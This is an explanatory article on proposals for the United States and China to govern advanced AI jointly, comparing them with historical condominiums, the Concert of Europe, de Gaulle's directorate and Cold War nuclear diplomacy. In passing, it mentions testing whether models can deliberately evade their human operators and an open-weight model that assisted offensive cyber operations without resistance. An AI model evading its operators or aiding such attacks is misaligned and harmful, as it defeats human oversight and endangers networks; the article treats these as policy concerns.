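# Proposals for the United States and China to govern advanced AI jointly

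## Why two countries, and what joint government of AI would cover

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence systems. Some statesmen, scholars and AI researchers have therefore proposed that the two governments manage the technology's dangers together, agreeing on terms between themselves first and bringing in other states later or not at all. In its fullest form, this would be a condominium, the diplomatic term for joint rule by two powers that also binds others. Most proposals are much more limited, and several consist of little more than regular talks.

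The case for having two rivals run AI safety for the world rests largely on their rivalry. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a race in which each government regards AI as critical to the contest for supremacy. Leaders who know nothing of the other side's testing and safeguards will assume that it has given up on safety in order to win. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that every month counts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his remark as the standard case against slowing down. A strict law in Brazil or Kenya would do little about this race, because it is going on elsewhere, and an accident in either the United States or China could still spread across borders.

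The argument for choosing these two countries rests on their capacity. Sheehan does not claim that capacity gives anyone a right to decide for others, which is a separate question. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not achievable for now, and he wants each country to improve its own safety work and share some information about it with the other.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Developers need very large amounts of compute, meaning chips and computing capacity, to train these systems and run them for users. Most American laboratories sell access to their best models, which they keep on servers they control. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and anyone with enough hardware can run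 and alter the model.

Misuse is deliberate harmful use of AI by people, for example in cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons. In June 2026 leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Sheehan writes that even the leading scientists in both countries do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful.

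Export controls are a government's limits on what its companies may sell abroad. The United States uses them to keep China from getting the best AI chips. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. This is harder for AI than for missiles because a model is a file that people can copy.

### Where the capacity is

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". He puts the United States' share of global GPU cluster performance at about 75 percent as of May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. (A GPU cluster is a large group of AI chips working as one machine.) These shares match those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, and those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) for the machines in its dataset. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates that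 since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The lower figure doesn't show that China's share fell, because the older estimate covers the performance of known clusters and the newer one comes from customs records.

The Chinese figure is uncertain under either method. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster data for China as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates their number in two ways, from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence about the resale market inside China. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) through 2025, and the median of 660,000 would be roughly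 a third of all China's compute.

A chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it. Chinese firms have rented capacity in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. This is partly why estimates of the American advantage differ so much. The consultancy BCG (2026) cites an analysis that puts the US stock of AI computing power at eight times China's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites a ratio of about 16 to 1, but that ratio compares the two countries' top laboratories and includes the computing power that the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

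The two countries are closer in the number of notable models they produce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits the United States with 50 in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Britain, France and Canada with one each. Epoch AI's staff pick these models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so the list is not exhaustive, and a model whose authors work in two countries can count twice. Comparisons between years also need care. Stanford HAI finds that output fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025, but comparing its 2025 figures with Segal's for 2024 (40 American and 15 Chinese models) would suggest that China's output doubled. The mismatch probably arises because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list.

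China's other strength is that it trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to Segal, while the United States attracts the most talented of them. But the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI, though the country still has more of them than any other.

These figures only partly support the word "bipolar". On compute alone, the United States would be the single leading country, and China joins it because of its models and researchers. Both countries also depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip. Most of the capacity belongs to companies, which produced more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, led by OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Segal thinks the Chinese Communist Party firmly controls its technology firms, but sees no such settled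 relationship in the United States, where the government would still have to get the laboratories to go along with any promise it made to Beijing.

### How far apart the models are

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models come in months or in percentages, and the two give very different impressions.

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, when the published data stop. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind, because it scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI used a method from the statistics of school exams, which assumes that a model's chance of solving a task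 depends on the difference between the model's capability and the task's difficulty. It estimated both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, which placed all the models on a single scale. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked about as good as American models that were only two months old.

Estimates put the top Chinese models less than 10 percent behind the top American ones. Stanford's index puts the gap at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reports. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

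CAISI's own results show how the same models can look nearly equal or far apart, depending on the test. On one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.5 each scored 96 percent. On a programming test that CAISI has never published, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44; on a set of cyber tasks, the scores were 71 and 32. Strong models score almost equally on tests they have nearly mastered, so an average that relies heavily on such tests will show them near parity. Assessments of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, differed in the same way. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek article in Spanish, says that it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers,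 found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, a result that carries more weight for questions of safety.

Sources also disagree about whether the gap is closing. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported by NDTV, found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. In late November 2026, however, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months. The article points to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and to new defences against distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. It also cites an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47.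 The nine-month figure is a projection, and some of the difference in scores may come from new tests, because the index had changed its method in the preceding weeks.

Estimates of how many months the United States leads by generally compare public releases. American laboratories often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. Test scores are also a poor guide to how much people use AI, and China may be ahead in use. BCG cites a projection that China would process over half of the world's tokens, the units of text that models read and write, in the second quarter of 2026.

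Even if the American lead is as long as nine months, a dangerous ability that first appears in an American model will probably appear in a Chinese one before the two governments could negotiate a treaty about it.

### What the two governments could manage together

At a minimum, the two countries could agree on a channel for warnings. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into networks in the other, the channel would help officials tell the accident from an attack. The only obligation would be for the two governments to talk to each other.

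Military uses are a larger issue. Segal notes that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model to support operations in Iran, and China has a long-standing policy of quickly transferring civilian technology to its military. The two countries might agree that humans must make certain decisions, above all whether to launch nuclear weapons. This would be bilateral arms control, in which the two rivals limit only themselves.

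The two countries might also deal with dangerous capabilities, whoever uses them. Sheehan suggests that they share tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its human operator. But learning how to test for an ability can come close to learning how to build it. His rule of thumb is to share techniques that improve safety far more than capability, for instance by 25 percent compared with 2 percent. A stricter agreement would set a common threshold above which neither country would allow a model to be released.

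Open-weight models are one way private groups could gain access to advanced AI. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, observes that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust these are. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber operations without resistance. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Washington and Beijing could agree to make developers hold back the weights of models above a certain level of capability. This would deprive criminals of those models, but also the universities and small companies abroad that download Chinese models for free.

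An agreement on the pace of development would reach deeper into each country's economy. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some kind of slowdown after a series of disturbing incidents, but El Financiero sees little willingness in either government. ChinaTalk doubts that an agreement is necessary. It cites estimates that America's advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that by distilling American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to distill, so the United States could restrain its own companies and probably stay ahead. If this argument holds, it removes one of the main reasons for seeking Beijing's consent, but it depends on the distillation estimate, for which the evidence is thin.

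A joint arrangement would come closest to a condominium in controlling the technology's spread to other states. The United States already controls part of this alone. In mid-2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from a newly released model, and BCG recounts that the company had to suspend the model for every customer. The two powers together could go much further and decide which countries may buy advanced chips or train frontier systems at all. Supporters would call this non-proliferation, the effort to keep a dangerous capability from spreading. The burden would fall on the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, all of which Segal describes as trying to depend less on Washington and Beijing.

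Proposals for the United States and China to govern AI jointly range from a hotline between Washington and Beijing to joint control over who in the world may build the technology. India or Brazil would have little reason to object to a hotline but strong reason to resist joint control. Almost every judgement about a proposal's feasibility, its legitimacy and how other states would react depends on where it falls in this range.

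## Condominium, concert and directorate: three models of great-power management

Diplomats have separate names for the ways great powers have tried to manage world affairs together. In a condominium, two powers jointly rule a territory or a matter, including through rules that bind others who had no part in making them. In a concert, several great powers consult regularly, restrain one another and settle disputes by shared norms. In a directorate, a small inner group makes decisions on behalf of a larger body of states. Politicians and journalists often use the terms interchangeably, though the three arrangements involve very different amounts of power over others.

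### Condominium in law

Condominium began as a legal term for a territory over which two or more states hold sovereignty jointly. Each state has a share in the whole territory, much as two people can own a house together without dividing up the rooms.

British and Egyptian forces conquered Sudan in 1898, and in January 1899 the two governments agreed to rule it jointly, under both flags. A single official, the Governor-General, held supreme military and civil command and made law by proclamation. The khedive, Egypt's ruler, appointed him, but only on Britain's recommendation, and could not remove him without Britain's consent. Every Governor-General until Sudan's independence in 1956 was British. *The Development of the Governor-Generalship of the Sudan, 1899–1934* (2009) describes the agreement as a device by which Britain administered Sudan and Egypt paid for it.

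Britain had reasons to want Egypt as a nominal partner in Sudan. Annexation would have drawn protests from France and other powers, but British officials did not want to return Sudan to Egypt, whose oppressive rule they blamed for the Mahdist revolt of the 1880s. The agreement left the legal relationship between the two partners unclear, according to the reference site Country Studies, and in practice Britain governed. Shared sovereignty on paper is therefore weak evidence of shared control. A joint US-Chinese AI body would raise the same doubt if one government supplied most of the inspectors.

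Britain and France really were equal partners in the New Hebrides, the Pacific islands that are now Vanuatu, and the result was duplication. They had conflicting claims and neither would give way, so they formed a joint government in 1906. Diplomacy and Commerce's *Condominium* describes three administrations, one French, one British and one joint, with the joint one partly elected after 1975. Travellers passed through two sets of customs, and residents dealt with two systems of law. A Spanish judge at first presided over the joint court. People nicknamed the arrangement the Pandemonium. The islanders had no say in the agreement, and a 1914 protocol barred them from becoming British subjects or French citizens, which left them stateless until independence in 1980.

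### The political sense of the word

In politics, two powers form a condominium when they jointly run affairs that belong partly or wholly to other states, such as the borders of a region, the spread of a weapon or the terms on which anyone may build a technology. They have to decide together and hold others to the decision, but the arrangement need not involve territory, a joint flag or a joint court.

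In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, made the idea part of a wider theory of how states keep order among themselves with no government above them. He credited five institutions: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war and the great powers. In his account, the great powers contribute partly by managing their relations with one another, which involves preserving the general balance of power, avoiding or controlling crises, and limiting wars. They also use their preponderance over other states, and Bull listed three ways they do so: acting alone in their own neighbourhoods, agreeing on spheres of influence, and acting jointly in "a great power concert or condominium".

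An article on the international relations website E-IR explains that, on this account, great powers hold their position "by right" as well as by strength. The article objects that the theory becomes confused because "management" loses its distinct meaning when it refers to the great powers' dealings with one another. The objection has some merit, since a deal between two great powers to end a crisis usually affects their neighbours too. Bull's division is still useful for sorting AI proposals. A warning channel between Washington and Beijing would be a way of managing their own relations, while a joint decision on which countries may train frontier systems would be a use of their preponderance over others. Bull later doubted that the superpowers were responsible enough for the role.

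Bull (1977) put concert and condominium under one heading in the chapter *The Great Powers and International Order*, and in the notes he referred readers to Carsten Holbraad's essay "Condominium and Concert" for the difference. Holbraad had published a study of German and British views of the Concert of Europe between 1815 and 1914. His essay appeared in *Super powers and world order*, a 1971 volume he edited when something like limited cooperation between the Western and Eastern blocs seemed to have replaced the Cold War. "Concert" recalls the several monarchies and their ministers after Napoleon, whereas "condominium" became common in political argument later, when there were only two superpowers and other states feared what they might agree on.

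Holbraad's volume also records a much weaker meaning of "concert", a temporary political agreement between two or more states. That meaning would cover almost any joint diplomacy. "Condominium" is also used loosely. In 1990 The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'Condo' on the Gulf* applied it to the United States and the Soviet Union working with Europeans and Japanese against Iraq, which looks more like a concert. Pitlo's *Major Power Rivalry and Condominium of Power* (2021) describes seven possible models for US-China relations from the American China scholar David Shambaugh, who lists a concert of powers and a condominium of power separately.

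### The Concert of Europe

In November 1815, after defeating Napoleon, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet periodically to discuss their common interests and the peace of Europe. In 1818 they admitted France, their former enemy. Lindley, a political scientist, calls this arrangement, the Concert of Europe, the first peacetime forum in which several states managed crises together. McMillan (2007) sees it as the start of modern international governance.

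The Concert worked more by habit than by written rule. The powers held congresses at Aix-la-Chapelle, Troppau, Laibach and Verona between 1818 and 1822, and later left most business to conferences of ambassadors. A government would consult the others before acting on a grievance. No power was supposed to take territory or exclusive influence for itself, humiliate another great power, or shut one out of a decision on its vital interests. Each had reason to hold back because it might need the same consideration in the next dispute.

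The Belgian crisis tested these habits. In August 1830 Brussels revolted against the Dutch king, whose enlarged kingdom the powers had created fifteen years earlier as a barrier against France. France sympathised with the rebels, and Russia, Austria and Prussia with the king. The five powers sent representatives to a conference in London instead of taking sides in a war. They imposed an armistice, accepted Belgian independence, declared the new state permanently neutral and promised to seek no gains of their own. When the Belgians chose a son of the French king as their monarch, his father refused the crown for him because Britain would not have tolerated it. When Dutch troops invaded in August 1831, a French army drove them back and then withdrew under British pressure.

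The settlement was much harder on the small states than on the large ones. The conference drew Belgium's borders and decided its foreign policy in advance. Belgium signed the terms of 1831 reluctantly. The Dutch king rejected them, so Britain blockaded his coast and France besieged his garrison in Antwerp, while the other three powers stood aside. He gave in only in 1839. The Concert prevented a general war by deciding the affairs of smaller states, and for the Belgians and the Dutch it came close to the political kind of condominium, except that five powers ruled instead of two.

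The Concert decayed largely because its members disagreed about its purpose. At Aix-la-Chapelle the Russian tsar wanted the powers to guarantee each country's domestic order as well as its borders. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, objected, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Alternative international orders*. Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to put down revolutions anyway, and Britain drew away from the congresses. The revolutions of 1848 brought down governments that had practised restraint, and in 1854 Britain and France went to war with Russia in the Crimea.

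Scholars disagree about when the Concert ended. Lindley thinks its influence had waned by the 1830s, even though it settled the Belgian question in that decade. Other historians see a revival after the Berlin Congress of 1878. Engelsberg Ideas' *How to renew world order* describes it as practically defunct by July 1914, when Britain proposed another conference of ambassadors and Germany declined.

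Later scholars still found the record attractive. According to *Coral Bell and the Concert of Power*, the circle around Bull in London noticed that Europe had no war for mastery of the continent for a century after 1815. The timing alone doesn't show that the Concert kept the peace, and Lindley reports much debate over how effective it was and why. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, more cautiously treats the concert as an ideal type, a simplified model against which to compare real cases. According to Aspenia Online, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance argued after the Cold War that a workable concert requires all the powers to take part. By that standard, the United States and China would not qualify if they left out the European Union, India and Russia, however considerate the two were towards each other.

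### De Gaulle's directorate

The best-known plan for a directorate came from Charles de Gaulle, who wanted France to be part of it. In July 1958 American and British troops landed in Lebanon and Jordan without French participation. That September de Gaulle, who had just returned to power, sent a memorandum to President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. De Gaulle (1958), in *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower*, complained that NATO members shared the risks but not the decisions. He wanted a new organisation, with France as a direct member, to take joint decisions on political questions affecting world security. It would also draw up war plans, including plans for using nuclear weapons, carry them out if necessary, and oversee commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean. He said France would not develop its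 part in NATO any further until it got this.

De Gaulle never used the word "directorate" (Goodman, 1967, *de Gaulle's NATO policy in perspective*), but American and British officials soon did. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1958) records their view that de Gaulle had found a real problem in NATO but that his solution, a "tripartite inner directorate", was unacceptable. Eisenhower replied to de Gaulle in October that the United States could not adopt a system that made other allies think a few governments were deciding matters of vital interest to them without their participation.

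NATO then had fifteen members, so the plan would have excluded twelve. NATO's secretary general, Paul-Henri Spaak, drafted a reply that an American diplomat described as "vigorously opposed to the triumvirate", according to the notes to Dulles (1958), *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to Secretary General*. The West German chancellor had been friendly after de Gaulle courted him in person, but Goodman heard senior German diplomats denounce the idea bitterly. Germany supplied more troops than any other European member, yet the plan would have made it a second-class member. Some of these diplomats would have accepted an inner group of five or seven with rotating seats.

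NATO already had some experience of inner circles. In its first years, the American, British and French representatives met privately before each council session. The Dutch, Canadian and Norwegian representatives resented this and began holding their own meetings as the "Little Three", and from 1950 they had considerable influence on NATO's decisions. The same three large powers also made up a formal military body, the Standing Group, which often reached no decision because their governments sent it conflicting instructions. An inner group can thus lead excluded members to form a group to counter it, and its own members may still disagree.

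The United States offered de Gaulle talks instead of an organisation. Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, met the French and British ambassadors in Washington twice in December 1958, and the three powers held further meetings on the Far East and Africa. De Gaulle was not satisfied, and by 1960 he was demanding an equal voice in any decision to use nuclear weapons, in effect a veto over the American and British arsenals. Goodman concludes that he cared chiefly about public recognition of France as a world power, and Eisenhower said much the same after he retired. But both men were critics of the plan, and de Gaulle's complaint about shared risk had merit whatever his motive.

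A directorate can exist only within a larger organisation that it leads. NATO's smaller members had at least signed the treaty and could speak in its council. The United States and China are not in an alliance together, so they could form a directorate for AI only within a wider organisation, such as a UN agency whose decisions they prepared in advance.

### What these models are not

A sphere of influence differs from a condominium because the powers divide control rather than share it. In 1907 Britain and Russia split Persia into a Russian zone, a British zone and a neutral strip between them, without consulting the Persians. Each power could then act in its own zone without interference from the other. If the United States and China agreed that American AI rules should apply in Europe and Chinese ones in Central Asia, they would be dividing control over AI in the same way.

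Bilateral arms control limits only the two rivals that agree to it and does not place their allies under joint rule. It can still affect other states, and allies may dislike it. Bull (1963), in *Bombs and Balances*, argued that the détente of the nuclear test-ban treaty had worsened the superpowers' relations with some of their allies.

A hotline is an even more modest arrangement. The one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963 was a teletype line for urgent messages, and it did not restrict what either government could say or do.

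In a cartel, suppliers agree to limit sales or keep prices high. American and Chinese companies would be acting as a cartel if they jointly refused to sell advanced chips to the Gulf states. A cartel harms buyers, but they can still look for another seller or build their own factories. If the United States and China also banned such factories, and could stop anyone from building them, the arrangement would be a condominium.

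### Four questions

The labels overlap in practice, so it helps to ask the same four questions about every arrangement: who decides, who is bound, who enforces, and whether those bound consented. A state is bound if someone will try to make it comply. Almost any deal between the United States and China would affect other countries, but only some would bind them.

| | The 1963 hotline | The Concert of Europe | The New Hebrides |
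|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Washington and Moscow, each for itself | Five great powers, after consulting one another | Britain and France, partly together and partly apart |
| Who is bound? | The two governments, to keep the line working | The great powers, and smaller states whose disputes they settle | The islanders and the foreign settlers |
| Who enforces? | Nobody | Whichever powers are willing, sometimes with troops | British, French and joint officials |
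| Did those bound consent? | Yes | The great powers did; smaller states gave in under pressure or refused | The islanders did not |

The hotline is close to simple dialogue, and the New Hebrides were a full condominium. The Concert of Europe moved between the two. Its members sometimes restrained only one another, but in Belgium they decided the future of a people who had no vote at the conference. An AI arrangement could shift in the same way if the United States and China began by limiting their own laboratories and later cut off chips to any country that refused the same limits.

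Consent is the hardest of the four to judge, because countries may sign under pressure. Belgium signed the terms of 1831 because the alternative was worse, and Egypt signed the Sudan agreement while British troops occupied Egypt. If a country that depends on American or Chinese chips agreed to their AI rules, its consent would need the same scrutiny.

### The same rule without an agreement

Suppose that the United States and China each forbid their companies to publish the weights of models above a certain capability level. The two governments happen to choose the same level, without holding talks or making promises to each other. A university in Nairobi that used to download such models would lose access to them, just as it would under a joint ban.

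Going by the four questions, this is not a condominium. Each government decides alone, polices only its own companies, and can repeal its rule without breaking a promise. The university has lost a supply of models, but neither government forbids it from training its own or downloading one from France.

A similar problem arises in competition law when rival firms charge identical prices. American courts do not treat parallel prices alone as proof of an agreement. They look for further evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting on its own. The equivalent test here is what Beijing would do if Washington dropped its rule. If Beijing would keep its own rule for domestic reasons, the two rules are separate national policies. If each government keeps its rule only as long as the other does, and watches for cheating, they have a tacit bargain, which amounts to bilateral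 arms control without a treaty.

Some writers call even a tacit bargain a condominium. Fletcher Forum's *A Condominium Without Commitments* applies the word to relations between the United States and Russia, drawing on the Australian scholar Coral Bell's concept of states silently acknowledging each other's spheres of interest to preserve the balance of power. The National Interest's *Two Cheers for Yalta* describes a related idea from the foreign policy expert Brendan Taylor, a "shadow condominium" that two rivals revive only in deep crises. Both accounts rightly include coordination without a signed agreement, but respecting a rival's sphere means leaving it alone, which is nearly the opposite of ruling it together.

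Identical national rules would become a condominium once the United States and China jointly made other countries obey them. For example, each might reliably stop selling chips to any country that trained a model above the limit, counting on the other to do the same. They could do this without a written agreement, which would leave other states with no text to contest and no meeting to ask to join.

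## The fear of US-Soviet condominium in the nuclear age

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for war with each other throughout the Cold War, but both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. From the early 1960s, French and Chinese leaders accused them of using this common interest to run the world together. The accusation was partly fair, since the two did try to deny other states the bomb, and Washington once sounded out Moscow about doing so by force.

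### Stimson's memorandum and the Baruch Plan

On 11 September 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, US Secretary of War Stimson sent President Truman a plan for controlling the atomic bomb (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*). He guessed that the Soviet Union would need between four and twenty years to build its own bomb, but thought the timing mattered less than whether Moscow would be a willing partner by then. He warned that if the United States kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet distrust would grow and a secret arms race would follow. At the Potsdam conference that summer, he had asked whether America could safely share the bomb with a police state, but he now believed that demanding internal reforms first would only cause resentment.

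Stimson wanted Washington to consult the British and then approach the Soviet Union directly. The United States would offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would lock away its existing bombs, provided that none of the three countries would ever use one unless all three agreed. They might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China could join later, and the agreement would eventually become part of the United Nations system.

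He left small states out because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group that included them. Many of these states, he wrote, had not shown their power or responsibility in the war. He thought loose debate at an international conference would make matters worse. He called the direct American approach the most important point in his programme.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) use this history to argue for US-Chinese talks on AI. They write that Stimson proposed sharing the American monopoly with Stalin and Churchill in a great-power "condominium" that would prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Stimson's memorandum doesn't contain that word or either leader's name, and the British partner would have been Clement Attlee, since Churchill had lost office in July. Stimson also didn't propose to stop other countries from building bombs.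 The three governments would have agreed on terms that bound only themselves, and he named no enforcer. This was arms control among three powers, with the unusual feature that each could veto the others' use of the bomb. It resembled a condominium only in that the three would have settled the terms before anyone else saw them.

Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, endorsed the plan in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. But Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred the science adviser Vannevar Bush's plan to negotiate at the United Nations, an approach Stimson had specifically warned against. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the UN route appealed to them because it put off substantive talks directly with the Soviets. In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission, made up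 of the Security Council's members and Canada.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and he insisted on keeping the veto. In December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further.

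Baruch's plan would have bound every country that signed it, and an international body would have enforced it. It involved far more international government than Stimson had in mind, but much less joint rule by two powers. The United States passed over Stimson's narrower agreement and failed to get Baruch's broader one. Stimson's approach might have failed too, since Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, before Stimson wrote his proposal.

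### Kennedy's sounding about China

By 1963 China was building a nuclear bomb, and President Kennedy hoped that the growing quarrel between Moscow and Beijing would make the Soviet Union a partner in stopping it. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed what followed from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In January Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of negotiating a nuclear test ban with Moscow was to halt or delay the Chinese weapon. Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, suggested a bargain that would address both Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and Washington's fear of a nuclear-armed China. He wrote that the two governments could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

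The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's top military officers, studied the options that spring, from diplomatic campaigns, blockade and sabotage to air strikes and even a tactical nuclear weapon. They considered open force unrealistic if the United States acted alone. China might give in quickly instead of escalating if the Soviets cooperated, but the chiefs doubted that Moscow would help.

In May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who complained instead about the multilateral force, a planned NATO missile fleet that would have given West Germany a part in decisions on nuclear use. Arthur Barber, a Pentagon official, drafted a series of steps that began with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and ended with joint US-Soviet air strikes. He thought the Soviets would never agree unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the missile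 fleet. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving it up, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved. American allies had reason to worry that Washington and Moscow would make a deal without them.

On 15 July Kennedy instructed Harriman, who was in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it. He said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, and that he could not isolate Beijing while France stayed outside the test ban. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) adds that he would not even admit he was worried. Burr and Richelson think he had little choice. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and he could hardly join the Americans against a fellow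 communist state.

Washington then discussed commando raids with the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, and found Moscow still unresponsive in 1964. China tested its bomb that October. Bundy later dismissed the whole matter as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The contingency plans that Burr and Richelson found are evidence against that, though they don't show that Kennedy had decided on an attack. The roles reversed in 1969, after fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, when a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites and got no encouragement.

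If Khrushchev had agreed in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union would have formed a condominium over China's nuclear programme. They would have made the decision without China's consent and enforced it, possibly by bombing. This was the closest the superpowers came to joint rule over another state's nuclear choices, and it failed because only the United States was interested.

### The test-ban treaty

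The Moscow talks produced the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Khrushchev refused all inspections on the first day, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, so the negotiators banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Britain was a full party to the talks, but its envoy, Lord Hailsham, acknowledged to Harriman that his instructions were to accept whatever the Americans and Soviets agreed on such a limited ban, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. His admission suggests that even the third country in the talks had little say.

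France was harder to satisfy. In *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy assured the French leader that Harriman and Hailsham had authority to negotiate only a test ban, and that any communiqué would make the allies' interest clear. According to the notes to Smith (1963), *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, his officials also considered, as an inducement, a draft message expressing willingness to discuss giving France nuclear information, but the American ambassador in Paris worried that its "fuzziness" would cause trouble later. De Gaulle refused to sign the test ban treaty. Beijing called it a fraud meant to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the three powers that negotiated it.

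The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 gave the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain each a veto over amendments, but it bound only the countries that joined. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and neither Washington nor Moscow tried to stop them by force.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The superpowers' most successful joint effort was a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted an identical draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Under the treaty, countries with nuclear weapons would not give them to anyone, and other countries would not make or acquire them. The draft defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition.

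The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the rest of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee saw it. As the committee's permanent co-chairmen, they were something like a directorate within it. But they needed other governments to sign. Mexico wanted the promises on disarmament and civilian nuclear technology to become obligations, Italy opposed a treaty without an end date, and Sweden asked for regular reviews. The text changed considerably before it opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

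| | Drafts of August 1967 | Outcome by July 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | A right to develop civilian nuclear energy | The same right, plus a duty on states able to do so to help others |
| Disarmament | A hope in the preamble | A binding duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which the members would decide on an extension |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority wanted them |
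| Inspection | Left blank | International inspection of civilian nuclear material in states without the bomb |
| Security assurances | None | A separate Security Council resolution on helping victims of nuclear attack or threats |

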